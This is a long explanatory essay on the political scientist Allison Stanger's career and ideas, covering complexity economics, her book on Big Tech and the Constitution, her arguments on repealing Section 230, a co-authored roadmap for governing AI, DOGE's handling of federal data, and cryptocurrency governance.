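Over the next few years, Stanger took several posts that brought her closer to economists and computer scientists. At the Santa Fe Institute she edited *Complexity Economics* (2020) with the economists W. Brian Arthur and Eric Beinhocker. Much of standard economics studies equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. Complexity economists think real economies may never reach it, because people have limited information and keep adjusting to each other.

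Arthur's best-known example is a bar that 100 people might go to, but that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 do. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because everyone goes if they expect a quiet night and nobody goes if they expect a crowd. So they have to keep trying different forecasts.

Arthur also studied markets in which success leads to more success. Ten people on a messaging service can form 45 pairs, but 100 people can form 4,950, so each new member makes the service more useful to the rest. A small early lead can then grow until rivals find it very hard to catch up, even with an equally good product. In testimony to Congress, Stanger (2024) called companies that benefit this way "network effect winners" and gave Amazon, Facebook and Google as examples.

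She was a senior fellow in technology and human values at Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics in 2019–20. She was teaching a Harvard seminar, "The Politics of Virtual Realities", when the pandemic forced it onto Zoom overnight in March 2020. She thought the move went well only because the students already knew each other.

That April she co-wrote the centre's *Roadmap to Pandemic Resilience*, a plan for reopening the country without repeated lockdowns. The *Roadmap* proposed raising the number of tests in the United States from about 150,000 a day to 5 million by early June and 20 million by late July. It also proposed tracing the contacts of infected people and supporting them while they isolated. Danielle Allen, the centre's director, led the work, and she and Stanger later led the GETTING-Plurality network together.

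In 2020–21, Stanger held the Library of Congress's chair in ethics and American history and a fellowship at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. She stayed at the Stanford centre as a research affiliate until 2023, working on *Who Elected Big Tech?*. She also led its Theory of AI Practice Initiative with James Guszcza, a data scientist. The Ash Center calls what appears to be the same project the Responsible Hybrid Intelligence Initiative. Hybrid intelligence means designing AI to work with human judgement, so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Stanger was therefore working on AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

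That same month she was in Vienna as a visiting professor of informatics at the city's technical university and a senior fellow at the Institute for Human Sciences. She is a founding member of Vienna's Digital Humanism Initiative, whose supporters want people to shape technology around human values instead of adapting themselves to technology. She edited *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (2024), a free textbook, with the computer scientist Hannes Werthner and others. The Ash Center says she has programmed in seven languages, including Fortran, Cobol, C++ and Java.

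### *Who Elected Big Tech?*

In June 2022, Stanger told Naudet that the book would be a political history of Amazon, Facebook and Google and their changing relationship with the US government. It would end just after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, when the largest platforms banned Trump. She wanted to know how private companies had come to uphold public order when Washington had failed to. She gave this shift of power as her reason for writing the book and did not mention Murray or her injury.

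She said the history began in 2002, "the year Facebook went public". Facebook was founded in 2004 and went public in 2012. If she meant 2012, the history would cover about nine years instead of nineteen.

Stanger intended to tell the story both from the top of each company and through employees from groups under-represented in its workforce. She wanted to know why the companies "saw the light" about Trump but not about how they treated their own staff. She also wrote of business having to "do the work of government", which is an odd description of the ban on Trump because the First Amendment would have stopped the government from silencing him, except in narrow circumstances.

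In the 2022 plan, she saw advertising as the main problem, rather than the companies' size or monopoly, because a company that sells attention can profit from foreign propaganda as easily as from shoe adverts. Breaking up such a company would not remove the incentive, since each piece could still make its money from advertising. She therefore thought Washington was using tools from another era.

Her explanation fits Facebook and Google much better than Amazon. In 2021, advertising brought in about 97 percent of revenue at Facebook and 81 percent at Google's parent company, but less than 7 percent at Amazon. Advertising is also hard to separate from monopoly, because people who dislike being tracked need another service to move to, and network effects make good alternatives scarce.

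That interview included little about AI. Stanger expected the next great change to come from cryptocurrencies and blockchains, the shared digital records they run on, and predicted that a new company would "rock our world" by building on them. Five months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Stanger has since become warier of cryptocurrency. According to Middlebury College, in her Berlin project she treats it as a "digital Wild West" in which experts profit and ordinary investors take the risks.

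Her argument about advertising was changing too. In the journal Daedalus, Stanger (2024) called privacy "a luxury good". She argued that richer people pay to avoid adverts, while poorer people get free entertainment in exchange for their data and "constant surveillance". She was now treating advertising as a problem of equality as well as national security. In 2022 she had already planned to discuss free speech and equal protection, but as implications of the companies' history.

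By December 2025 the Constitution had become central to her argument. In 2022 she had spoken of a "governance vacuum" that the companies themselves did not want. The abstract for her Harvard lecture, the Weatherhead Center's *Science and Democracy Lecture* (2025), describes "a constitutional crisis, not merely a regulatory vacuum". It calls technology companies "digital sovereigns", which exercise government-like powers without a government's constitutional duties. The First Amendment protects speakers from official censors but not from private algorithms that decide who gets heard.

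Stanger's *Who Elected Big Tech?* (2027) now has the subtitle *How Your Phone Hijacked the Constitution*. The publisher's description lists advertising, data collection and algorithms as sources of the companies' influence. The book covers the legal origins of their power, the way algorithms direct attention, and the growth of content moderation from simple rules into systems that outsiders cannot inspect. It then extends the argument to AI. The publisher does not name the three companies or mention their employees, but according to the lecture abstract, Stanger's research for the book included internal company documents and interviews with industry leaders. The book probably keeps some of the original history.

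Stanger's new book has almost the same premise as her 2011 course, that the Constitution alone cannot prevent manipulation online. The Murray event therefore probably did no more than sharpen her interest in speech.

In her April 2024 testimony, Stanger cited the book as a 2025 publication. Booksellers, including Wordery in its listing for *Who Elected Big Tech?* (2027), now give its publication date as 8 June 2027, five years after she described the original plan.

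## What does she propose for governing platforms and AI?

Stanger wants to end much of the legal protection that online companies have for the posts they spread. In April 2024 she asked Congress to repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that gives them this protection. By October she was also asking for a new law to replace it. Her proposals on AI, mostly developed with colleagues at Harvard, would have government do much more than prevent harm.

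### What Section 230 does

Suppose a diner falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant has rats. The restaurant can sue the diner for defamation, but a suit against the site will normally fail, because Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posted. A newspaper that printed the same complaint as a letter could be liable.

A second part of the law protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. At the 2024 hearing where Stanger testified, subcommittee chairman Bob Latta called the power to remove posts the sword and the protection for hosting them the shield (Miller, 2024, *Transcript*).

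Congress was responding to two court rulings. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, which did not screen what people posted, like a bookshop that cannot read all its stock. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it did screen posts. Companies that screened posts therefore faced more legal risk than those that didn't, and Congress wanted to remove that penalty.

### Her case for repeal

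In February 2024 Stanger and Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, argued for repeal in the Wired article *The One Internet Hack that Could Save Everything*. She presented its main arguments to a House subcommittee on 11 April. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Stanger (2024) wrote that reform might have been enough before generative AI, the software that produces text and images, but no longer was.

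She expected generative AI to automate the damage that social media already did, since it could produce unlimited disinformation. Recommender algorithms choose posts that hold people's attention, often by making them angry, and social media companies can profit even when those posts are nonsense. But she thought AI companies needed a healthier internet because their models learn from what people write, so she expected a society that communicates badly to get worse AI.

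Neither argument shows that repeal is better than reform. If algorithms spread machine-made lies, Congress could remove the protection for algorithms and keep the rest. Section 230 also covers only information from "another" provider, so it may already leave a company unprotected when its own chatbot defames someone. The argument about training data has become less convincing, because AI models have improved enormously since 2024 with Section 230 still in force.

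Her argument about speech is better. She and Lanier had written that nobody simply speaks for themselves online, because an algorithm determines how widely each person is heard. One passer-by yelling a threat at a family is unpleasant, but a million people threatening that family can silence it. Stanger thought liability would push companies to slow such attacks without suppressing ideas.

On commerce, she treated Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, as an experiment. X had welcomed the sort of posts that would create liability without Section 230, and one major investor estimated that it had lost more than 70 percent of its value. She concluded that repeal might even restore some of that value. But Section 230 applied to X throughout, so its losses are not evidence of how liability would affect a company. She also hoped that users would move to Bluesky and Mastodon, which she called decentralised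 autonomous organisations. Neither service is one, because the term refers to groups that govern themselves through votes and rules on a blockchain.

On national security, Stanger argued that repealing Section 230 would let the United States hold foreign content to a stricter standard and easily shut down TikTok, then Chinese-owned. A stricter standard is harder to defend because the Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive even communist propaganda from abroad. Later in April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring TikTok to be sold or banned, without changing Section 230. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

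### Lawsuits and moderation

Stanger told Congress that repeal would bring "an explosion of lawsuits" and more cautious moderation. She also said moderation would become "vastly simpler", because companies "need only uphold the First Amendment". Both predictions could come true, one after the other, if thousands of early cases eventually produced clear rules.

But the First Amendment does not bind technology companies, just as it did not bind Middlebury. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, three months after Stanger testified, the Supreme Court said that the amendment can even protect a platform's selection of posts for a feed as expression.

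Companies could still adopt First Amendment law as their own rule. They would then have to leave up most of the political lies and much of the abuse that Stanger complains about, since the government may not punish that speech either. They would also have to remove defamation, but a moderator cannot tell whether a review is right that a restaurant has rats, so the safest course would be to delete any review that a business disputed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that experts expected repeal to push platforms to either over-censor or stop moderating altogether.

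Stanger called repeal a simple matter of deleting 26 words, but those words contain only the protection for leaving posts up. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who testified beside her, pointed out that the whole law runs to about a thousand words. If Congress deleted only the 26, companies would lose that protection but keep their protection for removing posts, which would encourage them to remove even more. Stanger also asked in her testimony for a standard of "reasonable efforts" and an orderly way to settle disputed cases, both of which would need new legal text.

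Repeal would not make companies automatically liable. Anna Eshoo, a congresswoman who had helped negotiate the 1996 act, told the hearing that people who sued would still have to prove that a platform had failed to meet a standard of care.

Repealing Section 230 would probably make bad lawsuits much more expensive to defeat. Techdirt, a technology site that strongly defends the law, estimates that a company can get a case dismissed under Section 230 for $50,000 to $100,000, but would probably spend $5 million to $10 million to win on First Amendment grounds. On those figures, ten bad lawsuits would cost at most $1 million now and at least $50 million after repeal. Meta could afford that but a small forum could not, so repeal might strengthen the companies that Stanger wants to weaken. The difference would matter even if it were much smaller than Techdirt estimates.

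Wikipedia is the best-known organisation at risk. Stanger acknowledged the fear that defamation suits could ruin it financially, as she said had happened to Gawker, a gossip site. She was not convinced, because human editors with First Amendment rights write Wikipedia and its articles do not go viral. But a statement can be defamatory without going viral, and the First Amendment does not protect defamation just because a human wrote it. Gawker is also a poor comparison, because it went bankrupt in 2016 after losing a privacy case over a sex tape it had published itself. Section 230 could not have saved it.

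### From repeal to "repeal and renew"

By October 2024 Stanger had changed her proposal. In *Sunset and Renew*, written with Lanier and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, she argued that "merely repealing Section 230 is insufficient". The three wanted a new law that would keep the protection for people's direct speech and remove it when a company's algorithm amplifies posts to hold attention.

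This is close to the reform that Stanger had rejected in April, and it addresses the worry about Wikipedia much better, since Wikipedia does not sell virality and would stay protected. Stanger and colleagues thought the line would be easy to draw because companies openly advertise and sell this kind of amplification. That is true of Facebook, but the line is harder to draw for a hobby forum that puts the threads with the most replies at the top, which also rewards attention but sells nothing.

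In a short guide for policymakers in *Policy 101*, Stanger, Nazir and Hubbard add two measures that do not depend on lawsuits. Platforms would have to let users take their data and contacts elsewhere, and to work with rival services, as telephone networks do. People could then leave Facebook without losing touch with the people who stay. They also call for investment in online services that do not need to maximise profit.

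### The law in late 2026

Section 230 remains in force. On 17 December 2025, Lindsey Graham, Richard Durbin and eight other senators from both parties introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act*, which would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. The Senate Judiciary Committee page *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Kids Online* lists the bill as still awaiting consideration. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

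A narrower bill with better prospects would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on 17 November that senators had put the bill into an amendment to the annual defence bill.

Courts have moved faster. Juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable in March 2026, according to MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026). The Los Angeles case concerned harm to a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's posts and not to the platforms. Much of this litigation depends on whether the harm came from features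 the company designed, such as endless scrolling, or from videos other people made.

On 10 August the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from suit. Meta and TikTok therefore cannot immediately appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and more than 3,000 lawsuits can proceed. In their Techdirt posts, *section 230*, Masnick and Beadon object that early dismissal was the whole value of the law. MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported that Meta was also asking the Supreme Court that week to review a Nevada ruling that let a similar case proceed.

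Stanger had expected repeal to set off a wave of lawsuits and let courts work out rules for the digital age. The wave of lawsuits has begun without repeal, and courts have started to work out the rules.

### A roadmap for AI

GETTING-Plurality (Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality) is a research network that studies how to govern new technology and how to use it to improve government, for example by helping large groups deliberate. "Plurality" refers to the idea that intelligence takes many forms, human and possibly artificial. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality* named Danielle Allen as the network's leader and Stanger among its advisers, fellows and researchers. Stanger later became co-director.

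Its broadest statement on AI is *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024). Stanger was one of six authors, who declared that they had contributed equally, so the ideas are not hers alone. Omoaholo Omoakhalen joined as a seventh author for the journal version (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025).

The *Roadmap* is based on Allen's theory of power-sharing liberalism. Most rules for AI protect negative liberties, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Allen gives equal weight to positive liberties, meaning people's power to take part in running their society. From this, the *Roadmap* argues that technology should help people flourish, which they cannot do without autonomy, or control over their own lives. It holds that autonomy requires democracy, because everyone lives under rules that others help to make, and a share in the economy, because people without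 one have little control over anything.

Their example of software that advises judges on bail shows the difference. If the software learned from racially biased records, it may treat black defendants unfairly, and a focus on harms would catch that. But even if the software had no bias, judges could come to rely on it until they hardly decide cases themselves, and the public could stop respecting the courts.

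Allen and colleagues give government six tasks:

- Prevent harm from making and using AI, through existing agencies and a new body that coordinates them.
- Keep control of new capabilities by licensing the laboratories likely to produce them, testing their models continuously and setting conditions for release. Public agencies would need their own computing power to check the results.
- Stop criminals and other hostile users, partly with tools that identify AI-made images and recordings.
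- Pay for research into public benefits that companies may neglect.
- Bring more engineers and ethicists into public service.
- Strengthen democracy through civic education, ranked-choice voting and non-partisan primaries, so that the public can control the agencies doing the other five.

They also wanted an international agreement against using AI first to attack civilians or digital infrastructure, and against releasing powerful models openly without regulation.

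The authors reject the choice between addressing AI's present harms, such as bias, and preventing possible future catastrophes. They call it an organisational problem, since existing agencies can handle present harms and a new body can handle catastrophic risks. This leaves open how to divide a limited budget and what to do when the goals conflict. For example, a ban on unregulated open models might reduce the risk of catastrophe but leave more power with a few companies.

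Licensing raises the same difficulty. It gives the public some control over laboratories, but large companies can meet its costs more easily than newcomers. Microsoft, which has a large stake in AI, helped fund the network. The plan also relied heavily on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report on their most powerful models. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

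In *Terra Incognita* (2024), a review article for the Annual Review of Political Science, Stanger, Jakub Kraus and colleagues compared how states govern AI. (Jakub Kraus is not the Michael Kraus with whom she edited the book on Czechoslovakia.) They proposed two connected tracks for international governance, one for the whole world and one for a coalition of open societies. They concluded that "AI safety is AI governance", so engineers cannot make AI safe without people who study politics and the humanities.

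### DOGE and federal data

In early 2025 Stanger wrote about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which she thought Elon Musk was using to take power for himself. DOGE had been set up that January to cut costs. It was under Musk, whose companies held federal contracts and answered to federal regulators. In *Efficiency − or empire?*, Stanger compared this arrangement with the British East India Company, which began as a trading firm, gained the right to mint money in 1677 and ended up ruling much of India.

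The comparison shows how commercial and public power can merge, but the East India Company had its own army and a royal charter, whereas Musk held a temporary post that depended on the president and left it at the end of May 2025. Stanger also suspected a coordinated plan to put America's money in private hands. She pointed to Trump's own cryptocurrency and DOGE's apparent link with another, Dogecoin, which are weak evidence of such a plan.

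Stanger (2025) argues in *DOGE threat*, published on 6 March, that Musk's AI company, xAI, might train its models on federal data that no competitor could get. DOGE had access to at least seven sensitive federal databases, anyone who could read the records could copy them, and some of DOGE's staff also worked for Musk's companies.

Stanger thought these records were better than anything on the public internet because they show what people did and what happened next. Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, records treatments and results over decades, including for people who never go online. A company that learned from such records might predict which treatments work or how a tax change would affect the economy. It could sell its predictions to insurers, investors and cities until they depended on it.

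She probably overstated the advantage. Medical records show what happened after a treatment, but not always whether the treatment caused it. Patients who get a strong drug may die more often because they were sicker to begin with, and a model trained on their records could wrongly predict that the drug raises the risk of death. But even imperfect predictions would be valuable to a company with exclusive access to the data.

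The White House press secretary denied that anyone was using the data to train Musk's models. Stanger replied that answers from xAI's chatbot, Grok, did not clearly rule this out. Those answers prove nothing, because a chatbot's statements about its own training data are unreliable.

More evidence of careless handling came later. Schneier (2025) said in his June *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* that DOGE staff had removed data from several agencies, in part to train AI systems. Bruce Schneier is a respected security expert, but he also belongs to GETTING-Plurality. In August 2025 Charles Borges, the chief data officer at the Social Security Administration, became a whistleblower, alleging that DOGE staff had copied the agency's records on hundreds of millions of people to a poorly supervised cloud server. In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted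 in court that DOGE staff at the agency had shared data through an outside server without approval.

These disclosures support Stanger's warning that staff could take the records, but not her suspicion that the records would go to xAI.

### AI, power and cryptocurrency in 2026

Stanger fears AI companies but still uses their products. In August 2026 she wrote in The Wall Street Journal that "AI used well can strengthen thinking", and NPR asked her to explain. In the interview, WKYU's *College professor shares why she believes AI can help 'strengthen thinking'*, she said she outlines her argument and writes the first draft herself, then has the AI check her prose and play devil's advocate. She compared it to having the mathematician John von Neumann on call at all hours, but said a human must still judge the result.

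When the interviewer asked whether AI weakens the mind, Stanger said she "absolutely" worried about it and attributed part of the problem to the concentration of power rather than the technology. That answers a different question, because a student who lets a chatbot write every essay will get no practice at writing, whoever owns the chatbot. Stanger had decades of practice before she used one. Her advice to teach students to think for themselves is more relevant, but she did not explain how to do it when the chatbot is always available.

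Stanger also examines concentrated power in her Berlin project, *Democracy in the Age of Cryptocurrency*. She traces how money has affected governments since ancient coins, and studies how democracies can govern a currency that operates across national borders. Middlebury College reports that she is considering citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to work through a difficult policy question. She hopes these assemblies could write rules for cryptocurrency that are open to scrutiny and hard for the industry to influence.

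Organisers usually choose an assembly's members by lot, so they have no campaigns for a cryptocurrency company to fund, and they serve only until the work is done. In Ireland, 99 citizens studied the country's abortion ban and recommended changing it, and voters repealed it in a referendum in 2018. But an assembly on cryptocurrency would need experts to explain the subject, and many of them work in the industry. The Irish government could also put its assembly's advice to a national vote, while a cryptocurrency exchange can respond to one country's rules by moving to another.
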